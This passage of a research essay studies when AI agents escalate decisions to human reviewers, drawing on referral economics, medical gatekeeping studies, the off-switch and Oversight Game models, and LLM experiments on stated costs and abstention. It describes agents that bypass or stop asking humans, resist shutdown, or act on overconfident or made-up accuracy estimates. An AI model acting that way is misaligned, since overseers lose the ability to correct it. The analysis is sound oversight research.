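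Garicano and Santos recommend a partnership for such situations. The two professionals agree in advance who will handle which cases and how they will divide the income, including income from cases that the less skilled partner keeps, which makes hoarding less profitable. When the high-value cases are valuable enough, the partnership achieves the ideal result. When they are worth less, it may do so only by weakening both partners' incentives to work.

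They also consider a retainer, in which the less skilled professional pays in advance for the right to hand over any case at a fixed price. Every case then goes to the expert, which wastes the expert's time on simple ones. In one of their examples, a retainer is still the best arrangement when less than about half of the cases are low-value. A partnership is best from there up to 93%, and above that it is best not to refer cases. Over-escalation can therefore be worth accepting when most cases need an expert.

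The accounting firm Andersen illustrates the conflict. Its auditors often came across consulting work during audits. At first the auditors and consultants shared all income equally, which gave auditors good reason to refer the work but gave consultants little reward for effort. In 1988 the partners separated the two incomes and agreed that the more profitable side would transfer 15% of its income to the other. An auditor could then keep all the income from a consulting job or refer it for 15%, and auditors began to keep such jobs. In 1998 the consultants asked for arbitration to split the firm. This is a single case, told in hindsight. Garicano and Santos also cite data on New York lawyers who split fees, but they say the data cannot show whether those lawyers refer too few cases.

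Much of this difficulty disappears when the agent is a model in training. Garicano and Santos rule out a third party who could make up the difference between what the two professionals produce and what they receive, but the designer of a training reward can play that role. The designer can create points at will, and so can credit the agent with the full value of a case the reviewer decided without taking anything from the reviewer. The conflict returns when companies divide revenue. Intercom's original pricing gave it the auditor's motive for keeping work, and its later payment for prearranged handovers works somewhat like a referral share.

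Two other remedies may suit software better than people. Garicano and Santos mention an organisation in which one worker only diagnoses cases and passes them on. This removes the temptation to keep a case, but the organisation must pay someone who produces nothing else. A company that uses AI agents would instead have to run a second model that assigns cases and receives no credit for handling them. The other remedy is to ensure that keeping a case brings no profit. Law firms in referral networks usually charge nothing for passing on clients whose problems lie outside their field, because they could not have served those clients themselves. Similarly, an agent without permission to issue large refunds gains nothing by keeping claims that need one.

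### An agent that is unsure what the human wants

AI safety research starts from another conflict, in which a person wants to stop an agent but the agent could better achieve its objective by continuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this in 2017 as the off-switch game. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to allow the action or switch it off. Its objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them.

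Suppose the proposed action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows whether the action is good will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The agent gains 6 by deferring, which is the expected loss the human prevents.

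This gain depends on the agent's uncertainty. According to Overman and Bayati's (2025) summary of the central insight in *The Oversight Game*, the agent permits intervention only if it is unsure of its own objective and treats the human's choice as evidence about that objective. An agent trained to count the action as worth 10 in every case would expect 10 from acting and only 7 from waiting, so it would avoid the human even if asking were free.

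Asking may itself lower the payoff, but the agent in the example still defers if the reduction is less than 6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e. If asking doesn't lower the payoff, the agent then defers as long as the human errs less than 46% of the time. An agent with more information has less reason to defer. If the chance that the action is harmful falls to 1%, acting at once is worth 9.7, and the agent defers only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time.

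When the agent's estimates are right, bypassing such a human also serves the human's interests. The danger is that an agent with misplaced confidence in its estimates will do the same calculation and bypass the human too. Overman and Bayati also cite later work by Garber and colleagues, who found that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist being switched off.

### The Oversight Game

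Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to a series of decisions and let the human choose whether to pay attention. At each step, a trained model with fixed parameters proposes an action. A separate control policy for the agent then chooses to "play" (carry out the proposal) or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee" without seeing the agent's choice. The human can change the proposal or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposal goes ahead. Since the human cannot override an agent that chooses to play, safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

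The main theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means that a single function, the potential, tracks both parties' incentives. When only one party changes its behaviour, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as the potential does. The human's total reward therefore equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's behaviour.

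The second, the ask-burden assumption, is that in every state this remainder is at least as high when the agent plays as when it asks, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. The theorem is that, under these two assumptions, if an agent switches from asking to playing in one state and its own expected reward does not fall, the human's expected reward does not fall either.

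Since the agent's expected reward has not fallen, the potential has not fallen either. The change in the human's expected reward is the change in the potential plus the change in the remainder. Neither is negative, so the human's expected reward has not fallen.

Overman and Bayati's formal ask-burden assumption restricts only the human's remainder, so their safety guarantee does not require a penalty for asking. In one of the arrangements they use to satisfy the assumption, the agent incurs no such penalty. Their introduction, however, describes the assumption as capturing the idea that the agent incurs a penalty for deferring.

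As shown earlier, charging the agent $20 for a $5 review makes it keep the lamp claim at the shop's expense, even though the supervisor would check it, so the theorem's conclusion fails. The game still has a potential, because the extra $15 depends only on the agent's choice. But that potential includes a $15 deduction for asking that the shop does not bear, so the shop's remainder must be $15 higher when the agent asks, which violates the ask-burden assumption.

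In a single decision where everything else is shared, the assumption therefore holds only if the agent's escalation charge is no greater than the real review cost. This is the same limit the earlier analysis reached. The theorem does not protect against excessive escalation, since an agent that escalates for free satisfies the assumption and may still send the supervisor too many easy cases.

Undetected errors violate the other assumption. If the shop finds only one error in four, the agent avoids most of the damage from a wrong decision unless it asks and the supervisor checks. This advantage depends on both parties' choices, so no single potential function can represent both parties' incentives.

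The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the theorem is then straightforward, since anything that raises one party's reward raises the other's. In their second construction, the human can only shut the system down, and they assume that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. Any action worth taking for the agent is then worth taking for the human, so the result follows directly. But the assumption excludes actions that are worth more to the agent than to the human, which are the main reason to want oversight.

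They also prove a weaker result for parties whose rewards differ slightly. If each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and the agent switches from asking to playing without lowering its own reward, the switch lowers the human's reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. With γ at 0.99, a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. The penalty for entering lava in the gridworld experiment described below is 50, so even small differences in reward could allow a loss nearly that large.

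A shared reward does not guarantee good coordination either. In that experiment, the two players jointly receive the following rewards on a step that would lead into lava, not counting a small penalty for each step.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But if the agent acts without asking and the human trusts it without looking, neither can improve the result alone, because asking a human who is not looking only adds a penalty of 0.1. A larger penalty for entering lava would not change this. Overman and Bayati prove that there is a safe way to play with the least possible oversight, and that neither party can improve on it without making the outcome unsafe. They also cite a proof that players who learn separately in such games reach an equilibrium,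 a state that neither can improve alone, but it does not establish which one.

Overman and Bayati took a model that had learned to cross a gridworld map and placed lava on its route. The simulated human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates at which the agent asked and the human oversaw fell from about 50% to 28.2%. Starting near 50% helped them reach this good outcome, because with the penalties used here, the agent gains by asking whenever the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time.

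The margin is narrower when errors and reviews cost similar amounts. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of a case, an error costs 4, and the review cost of 1 is split equally between asking and overseeing. The agent gains by asking only if the human checks more than 31% of the cases it hands over. If the human checks fewer, the agent can learn to stop asking even when it is charged correctly.

Overman and Bayati also tested language models on 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one playing the agent and the other the human, learned separately from the same reward. By the end of training, the agent asked at an average of 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones across ten runs. Both asking and overseeing were penalized throughout, so this is good evidence that penalizing escalation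 need not cause under-escalation. But the "human" was a model that shared the agent's reward, and its oversight always made a risky step safe in these tasks, so the experiment could not show what happens when a real reviewer would prefer to do something else.

### When the reviewer stops looking

A human reviewer does the work of checking but may suffer little from a missed error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how this affects the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive. That pay rises sharply as AI systems become more reliable, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort on work that is already correct. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may respond by delaying its use of AI, accepting occasional failures without any human check, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert.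 The Initiative's summary gives no figures, but a simplified version of the problem shows how such a paradox can arise.

Suppose a careful check of an AI's work costs a supervisor $0.50 worth of effort, and an error costs the shop $100. The shop cannot see whether the supervisor checked, and it cannot impose fines. It can only pay a wage for each case in which no error comes to light. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, a supervisor who does not check loses the wage 10% of the time, so a wage of $5 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. The check prevents $10 of expected losses, so the shop will pay. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the wage has to be $50, but the check prevents only $1 of expected losses, so the shop will not pay it.

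In this example, the shop stops paying for careful checks once the AI's error rate falls below about 7%. Checking would be worth the effort down to 0.5%, but between those two rates it costs the shop too much to ensure that the supervisor does it. A bonus for each error caught would avoid the steep rise, since the expected payment stays at $0.50 per case whatever the error rate. But the shop would have to confirm that each reported error was real, or the supervisor could earn money by overturning correct decisions.

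How the agent escalates affects how much the supervisor must be paid to review carefully. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, an agent with the best threshold escalates cases on which its own answer would be wrong 37.5% of the time. At that rate, a wage of $1.33 per case would be enough in the shop. If the agent escalates everything, the rate falls to 25% and the required wage rises to $2. The difference is far larger with a much better agent, because it would have decided nearly all the unnecessarily escalated cases correctly. Free escalation therefore also makes careful review more expensive. The Initiative similarly advises companies to prefer AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look.

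Reviewers can also receive cases that they should hand back. Griebenow and Kifmann (2022), in *Diagnostics and Treatment*, model a family doctor and a specialist whose diagnostic findings are private. Specialists treat some patients better but cost more. The best contract can include an extra payment to the family doctor for treating a patient without referral, or to the specialist for sending a patient back. The extra payment to the family doctor is an implicit charge for escalating. The payment to the specialist leaves the family doctor's fee unchanged and relies on the specialist to correct unnecessary referrals.

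Both methods depend on the reviewer examining the case. If the reviewer approves the agent's proposed decisions without reading them, an escalated case is no more likely to be decided correctly than one the agent decides alone. An agent that shares credit for the outcome then gains nothing by escalating, so even a small penalty for asking will train it to stop.

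## What happened when doctors and other workers were charged for referrals

Family doctors who refer patients to hospital specialists are the closest human equivalent of an agent that escalates, and some health systems have charged them for referrals. If referrals fall under such a charge, some of the lost referrals may have been worth less than they cost. Showing under-escalation therefore also requires evidence about which patients the doctors stopped referring and whether those patients were harmed.

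### Fundholding in England

In Britain's National Health Service, patients need a referral from a general practitioner (GP) for non-emergency hospital care. Between 1991 and 1999, larger English practices could volunteer to become fundholders. The local health authority gave each fundholder a yearly budget to pay hospitals for certain kinds of planned surgery. The doctors could not take any surplus as pay, but they could spend it on services for patients or on better premises, which might bring them a profit when they sold the building. For practices outside the scheme, the health authority paid for these operations, so an extra one left slightly less money for all the practices in the area, typically about a hundred.

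Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2003), in *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour*, studied what happened when the government abolished the scheme. They compared how admissions changed among fundholders and other practices, using records from 7,105 practices for the two years before abolition and the two years after. A simple comparison of admission rates would have been misleading, because doctors who volunteer for a budget may already send fewer patients to hospital. They used the other practices to estimate how admissions would have changed anyway, for instance because of a national effort to shorten waiting lists.

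In 1997/98, fundholders had 3.44 fewer planned admissions per 1,000 patients than comparable practices outside the scheme. By 2000/01, when all practices worked under the same rules, the gap had shrunk to 1.48. Dusheiko and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to differences between the practices, and the other 1.96 to the budgets. They estimate that holding a budget reduced planned admissions by about 3.3%. For a practice with 6,000 patients, that is roughly 12 fewer admissions a year out of 370. The effect was 6.2% among practices that joined in the first four rounds and 1.2% among those that joined later.

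*The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006), the published version of the study, estimates that abolishing fundholding led to a 3.5% to 5.1% rise in former fundholders' admissions for the surgery they had been paying for. As a check, it compares this change with changes in two kinds of admission that fundholders had never paid for. The rise was 4.9% relative to other planned admissions and 3.5% relative to emergency admissions. This is good evidence that the charge caused the earlier reduction, since a general change in how these doctors worked should have affected the free admissions too.

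Fundholders could have saved money by letting patients enter hospital as emergencies, but the 2003 analysis found no detectable change in emergency admissions. The analysis also addresses the possibility that the change in non-emergency admissions was only in the records, since fundholders had reason to dispute operations that hospitals had wrongly billed to them but no reason to report missing ones. If that explained the whole change, recorded admissions should have risen all at once when the scheme ended. They rose in the first year and again in the second, so at least part of the change was real.

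It is less clear whether the lost operations mattered. Dusheiko and colleagues assume in their model that a practice refers every patient whose expected benefit is above some threshold, and that a price raises the threshold. If so, the patients who miss out are those with the least to gain. But the admission counts do not show who missed out. A specialist had to agree to each operation, so a specialist would probably have accepted many of the missing patients for surgery.

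The admission rate outside the scheme is not necessarily the right one either. Those practices referred patients almost for free, which encourages over-escalation. Fundholders faced something close to the real price of an operation, so the 3.3% drop may have been largely surgery that was not worth its cost. But fundholders paid nothing when they wrongly failed to refer someone, which encourages under-escalation, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

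The study did not measure patients' health. The steady number of emergency admissions suggests that few untreated patients became ill enough to need urgent hospital care, but those figures would not include a patient left with poor sight because of a cataract.

Fundholders also responded to details of the scheme that its designers may not have intended as incentives. In the last year before abolition, their planned admissions fell slightly further relative to other practices'. They could keep their savings after the scheme ended, and by delaying a referral they could avoid paying for the operation at all. The health authority based a new fundholder's budget on its recent admissions, and Croxson, Propper and Perkins found in *Do doctors respond to financial incentives* (2001) that practices increased their hospital use before joining and so received larger budgets for as long as the scheme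 lasted. If a company sets an AI agent's escalation allowance from its past escalation rate, the supplier who adjusts the agent would have the same motive to raise that rate beforehand.

A charge spread over many practices had no clear effect. After abolition, groups of around 20 practices shared the cost of planned surgery, so doctors in smaller groups bore more of the cost of each operation. Dusheiko and colleagues found no significant relation between group size and the number of admissions.

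### Penalties in American health plans

A health maintenance organisation (HMO) is an American insurer that provides care through its own or contracted doctors for a fixed premium, so it loses money when those doctors order more care than it budgeted for. In the 1980s many HMOs withheld part of their doctors' pay to cover possible deficits, and some added other penalties. Alan Hillman of the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 302 HMOs about such arrangements. According to the Los Angeles Times article *HMO Incentives May Peril Patient Care, Report Says*, he warned that some incentives, especially in combination, suggested conflicts of interest that might harm the quality of care. His survey covered payment rules, so it could not show whether the quality of care suffered.

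In 1989 Hillman, Mark Pauly and Joseph Kerstein compared HMOs to find out whether financial incentives affected what doctors did. Penn LDI's *Physician Financial Incentives in Managed Care* calls this a landmark study and says there was no consensus at the time that they did. Hillman and his colleagues found that HMOs were more likely to break even if their doctors were personally at risk for the cost of outpatient tests. This does not prove that the doctors ordered fewer tests, because an HMO that passes part of the bill to its doctors will save money even if they change nothing.

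The study concluded that some financial incentives influence how doctors treat patients and others do not, but it did not determine how they affect quality. Its findings on visits and finances do not establish that penalties reduced referrals, so they cannot show which referrals were lost or whether patients suffered. NBER's *Incentive Effects of HMO Contracts* describes the dispute that followed. Critics feared that the incentives cut costs at the expense of quality, while supporters replied that plans could control costs without making care worse, and lower spending is compatible with both views.

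The review *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems* describes a large medical group that received a fixed sum per patient and relaxed its rules on access to specialists. On average, patients saw specialists as often as before, but chronically ill children saw them more often. The old rules may therefore have limited visits by children who were especially likely to need a specialist, although the average did not show this. The evidence is indirect, because the group relaxed access rules rather than removing a charge, and more visits do not always mean better health. Still, a company that introduces an escalation charge and tracks only the overall escalation rate could miss a drop in escalations among the cases most likely to need them.

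### Workload in a maternity unit

Workers may change what they hand over even when nobody charges or pays them for it. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016) studied 16,355 births over five years in a large British hospital. The midwives, who earned fixed salaries, handled straightforward births themselves and called in a doctor if a birth needed instruments or an emergency caesarean. Handing a mother over to a doctor freed much of the time the midwife would have spent on her, so midwives had more reason to do it when their workload was heavy.

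The study treats mothers whose labour began spontaneously as the simpler cases and those induced with drugs as the more complex ones. It estimates what happened as the workload rose from 0.39 to 1.90 mothers per midwife.

| | Low workload | High workload |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous labour: mother has an epidural | 32.0% | 22.8% |
| Spontaneous labour: doctor delivers the baby | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Induced labour: doctor delivers the baby | 37.1% | 42.3% |

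Busy midwives handed over more of the complex cases to doctors. In simpler cases, they saved time by arranging fewer epidurals, which require close monitoring. An epidural makes it more likely that a doctor will have to deliver the baby, so handovers in these cases fell. Across all births, the two changes cancelled out, so workload appeared to have no effect on handovers.

One possible explanation is that overworked midwives gave worse care, so more births went wrong and really did need a doctor. Freeman and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a higher workload did not lower the babies' Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition shortly after birth. Tears during delivery became more common at high workloads, but this was unrelated to the midwives' decisions about epidurals or handovers. The pattern is consistent with over-escalation of complex cases when midwives are busy, but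 it does not prove it, because nobody knows what the right treatment for each mother would have been.

The extra deliveries by doctors cost about £61 per induced mother. Fewer epidurals saved about £200 per mother in spontaneous labour, but some of these women went without pain relief they would have received on a quieter day. Freeman and colleagues estimate that with ten midwives always on duty, deliveries by doctors would fall by 2.1% among induced mothers and epidurals would rise by 6.1% among mothers in spontaneous labour. More staff can therefore reduce unnecessary handovers without a penalty for referrals, though in this unit they would also have increased the use of an optional service.

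In an earlier example, a penalty for work led an agent to escalate cases without trying them. The midwives also did less on the cases they kept. An agent under pressure to save computing time might likewise skip checks on easy claims and hand over the hard ones. Its overall escalation rate could stay the same.

### The cost to a junior doctor's standing

Junior doctors risk their reputation when they ask for help. For *Preserving professional credibility* (2009), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues observed hospital teaching teams in internal and emergency medicine for 216 hours. They then held 36 long interviews, using videotaped cases to bring out motives that people might not mention unprompted. They concluded that trainees consider their professional credibility as well as the patient's condition when deciding whether to ask a supervisor. The method is well suited to uncovering such a motive,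 but it does not measure how often the motive stops trainees from calling or what happens to the patients.

The review *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* reports that trainees worry about losing trust, independence or reputation if they ask for help when they shouldn't. When supervisors complain about earlier calls, trainees are less likely to call again, though perhaps only when it is unclear whether they need help. The threshold model predicts this pattern because a moderate charge changes the decision only in borderline cases.

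Senior doctors often want more calls than they get. Fierce Healthcare's *Residents, attending docs disagree on when to call for after-hours help* describes a survey on 34 situations that junior pediatricians face on call. In half of them, senior doctors were more likely than junior doctors to think that the junior should call immediately. The seniors favored these calls even though calls interrupt their evenings, which suggests that juniors escalate too rarely. But the situations were hypothetical, and the juniors may have judged the danger differently.

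One study found no evidence that trainee doctors ask for help less often when they worry about what the patient will think. In *Utilisation of in-consultation supervisor assistance in general practice training and personal cost*, Sturman, Tapley and colleagues used trainees' own records of 47,915 consultations in Australian general practice. The trainees asked a supervisor for help during 11.4% of them. In a survey of 778 trainees, 19% believed that asking lowered the patient's opinion of their competence. After adjustment for other differences, the odds that these trainees asked for help were 1.09 times those of the rest (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.31), which makes a large deterrent effect unlikely.

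This is consistent with Kennedy and colleagues, because the Australian trainees were worried about patients rather than supervisors. In an earlier survey of such trainees, 97% said their supervisor encouraged them to ask. Asking may not damage a trainee's standing with patients either. *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training* reports that 25% of trainees thought it improved the patient's opinion of them. Less confident trainees may both worry more and need more help, which would hide some of the deterrent effect.

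First-term trainees asked for help in 14.5% of consultations, and third-term trainees in 5.6%. A more experienced trainee should need help less often, as should a stronger AI model, so the decline does not necessarily reflect reluctance to ask.

### From doctors to AI agents

The fundholders reduced admissions even though the charge was mild. They could not pocket the savings, and health authorities often covered their deficits. AI agents could plausibly respond to a charge too, perhaps more strongly, because training directly adjusts a model towards whatever earns a higher reward.

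The doctors' restraint is harder to apply to AI agents. Under the threshold formula, an agent charged for escalating but not for errors would never escalate. Fundholders paid for operations and lost no money by failing to refer someone, yet they cut planned admissions by only a few per cent. Dusheiko and colleagues' model assumes that doctors value the benefit to their patients as well as income. *Time is money* reports on group interviews with 33 Norwegian GPs in 2022. The GPs accepted that fees might influence doctors' behaviour, but said that money did not directly decide whether they granted a referral or a prescription. People tend to describe their own motives favourably, but this account fits the small effect in England.

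Apart from the payment scheme, doctors who make errors risk complaints, lawsuits and the loss of their licences. A model in training faces no such outside penalties, so the designer has to include a penalty for errors in the reward. Earlier training may have given the model cautious habits that partly serve the same purpose, but a new reward can change those habits. The results from medicine may therefore understate how far a badly chosen penalty for escalating could push an agent towards acting alone.

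Missed escalations are hard to see in both settings. A hospital has a record of each patient it admits, but not of patients whose doctors should have referred them but didn't. However, an AI developer can run versions of an agent trained under different charges on the same cases, which was impossible with the fundholders. The developer can then list the cases the agent stops escalating when the charge is higher, and ask a supervisor to decide a sample of them. This would show directly whether the lost escalations would have been worth making.

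Training can discourage an agent from asking questions even if fatigue and embarrassment don't affect it. If people who score its replies during training mark down questions that annoy them, they penalize escalation, though nobody wrote that penalty into the reward. Supervisors do the same to workers when they complain about being called.

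## Whether language models respond to stakes stated in the prompt

Pay and penalties work on people because they care about their income. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the same methods will work on AI agents, which are "wired differently" and may have no self-interest. A developer could program an agent to care about its own resources, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who harms shareholders may be disloyal, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy does so because it lacks competence, not motivation.

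This objection is weak against rewards used in training, which work even if the model has no self-interest. It is stronger against incentives that exist only as words in a prompt, such as a promised bonus, which gives an agent a reason to act only if it wants the bonus. But a statement of what errors and reviews cost the principal is useful to any agent trying to do the task well.

### Promising the agent a bonus

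Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested whether stated stakes affect performance on 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several people's calendars. Some prompts included the message that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". A small language model solved 90.0% of the tasks without the message and 86.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). When Su sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more room to reason, and allowed a retry after a failed check, the agent solved every task with or without the message.

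This fits Kolt's view that the problem is often a lack of competence, but it is weak evidence about incentives in general. The small model already solved every task in three of the four categories, so the comparison depends on 15 scheduling tasks. The agent also could not escalate, and the message contained no figures that could have changed the best decision.

Su proposes a measure of how responsive an agent is to its contract, which has adjustable features including the bonus, model size, amount of reasoning and permissions. For each feature, the measure is the percentage change in the principal's return on investment divided by the percentage change in that feature, with the others held fixed. An agent counts as incentive-responsive if the measure differs from zero for at least one feature. In a simulation, the measure was 0.04 for the bonus, too small to distinguish from zero. For permissions,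 it was 0.53 when Su raised them and 1.03 when Su cut them.

The measure does not separate incentives from ability. If a shop lets its agent issue larger refunds, the shop's return may rise because the agent can now finish more cases. The simulated agent also chose its effort by a formula that Su wrote, so its response to a bonus is not evidence about language models. A more informative measure for escalation would be how far the agent's threshold moves when the charge changes.

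### Telling the agent what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, use information about the principal's costs. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The right answers came from records of real human decisions.

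Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and made a prediction. It usually also received a signal, a sentence about how accurate a simple statistical rule is on similar cases. For example, one signal was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and decided whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers used the signal to vary the prediction's apparent chance of being right without relying on the model's own estimate.

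The first prompts stated no costs. Every model escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose, but some escalated far more than others. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below uses the threshold formula in reverse to give the ratio of error cost to review cost at which that threshold would be optimal.

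| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost / review cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the prediction is certain to be right. In the paper's figures, higher thresholds go with more escalation, although its introduction states the reverse. Model size does not explain the differences in threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

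None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, since the models did not know the costs. But a company that installs a model without stating its costs still gets a threshold, which may not suit those costs. In the shop from the earlier example, an error costs 20 times as much as a review. If the models applied these same thresholds to refund claims, six of the eight would escalate too few of the shop's claims.

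To estimate the models' confidence in their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and measured how often each model escalated. They then found the accuracy figure at which that model had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The method assumes that a model's own assessment of a case affects escalation in the same way as an accuracy figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

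Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident, with the highest average estimate of its own accuracy (97%), yet it was among the models that escalated most readily. The accuracy signal had less effect on escalation in moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The six models that were given these dilemmas each escalated at least 68% of them, with or without a signal.

The researchers then told two of the models that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table gives the share of decisions that matched this threshold.

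| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the stakes in the prompt hardly improved Qwen3.5-9B's decisions unless the model could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini's decisions improved with the stated stakes alone, and further with more reasoning. Neither model had anything to gain, so stated stakes can change an agent's decisions without appealing to its self-interest.

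It is less clear that the models used the stated ratio of 4. Both had implicit thresholds far below 75%, so anything that made them more cautious would have raised their scores, including just mentioning serious errors. A second test with a ratio of 2, for which the best threshold is 50%, would have helped settle this. The results for runs with more reasoning are also less precise, because those runs used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

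Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, gave far better results. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded the cost of a review. The examples covered six ratios from 2 to 50 and three of the four main tasks. The trained model made almost every decision correctly, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

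When the researchers stopped giving the model its accuracy figure, its score on the two tasks they checked fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This did no harm at most cost ratios, because any figure in that range is high enough to act at a ratio of 2 and low enough to escalate at a ratio of 50. But at a ratio of 4, the invented figures nearly always led the model to act, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right. The training had taught it to apply a cost ratio to a known accuracy, but not to judge how likely it was to be right. An agent handling refund claims would rarely receive an accuracy figure.

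### Changing the size of the stakes

Other researchers have varied the stated stakes, although they studied abstention rather than escalation. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t points, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. Raising t is like lowering an escalation charge, because both make not answering more attractive.

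Moon tested four small open models, each saved at three stages of its later training, on short factual questions. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" increased this to 91%. Changing t had much less effect. A higher t should never lower abstention, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it.

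Models that already abstain on over 90% of questions have little room to abstain more. However, four models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions also barely responded, raising their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, one model made decisions that no fixed estimate of its chances of being correct could justify on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

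The models also abstained on many questions they should have answered. Moon separately asked each model whether its answer was correct, used labelled examples to turn the response into a probability, and had a program compare that probability with t. At t = 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, while the models answered only 7% when they decided for themselves. But the procedure needs suitable examples. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than the models' own decisions.

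The models Moon tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' test, four frontier models abstained more as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for errors. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose, even on very hard questions. The models' stated confidence hardly changed either. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer had a negligible effect.

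The researchers then applied the best rule to each model's stated confidence after the fact, so that a model answered only when its confidence was high enough to justify risking the penalty. This raised all ten models' scores on the hardest questions at penalties of 10 or more. Every average was still below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because the models were overconfident.

Rewarding abstention had a larger effect in one study. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models they would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so a model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure. They also asked for the model's confidence and gave it a short list of principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. When they varied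 the parts of the prompt, the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on which questions the models answered.

This seems to contradict Moon's finding, since t is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests an explanation based on a reading of Zong and colleagues' detailed results: the models may respond more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to the size of the reward.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared the effects of the size of the penalty and the instructions. They removed the right option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, so abstaining was the only good response. Under the scoring stated in the prompt, a right answer earned 4 points, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 0.5, 1 or 2. They measured how often six models chose a wrong option on questions the models had reliably solved when the right option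 was included.

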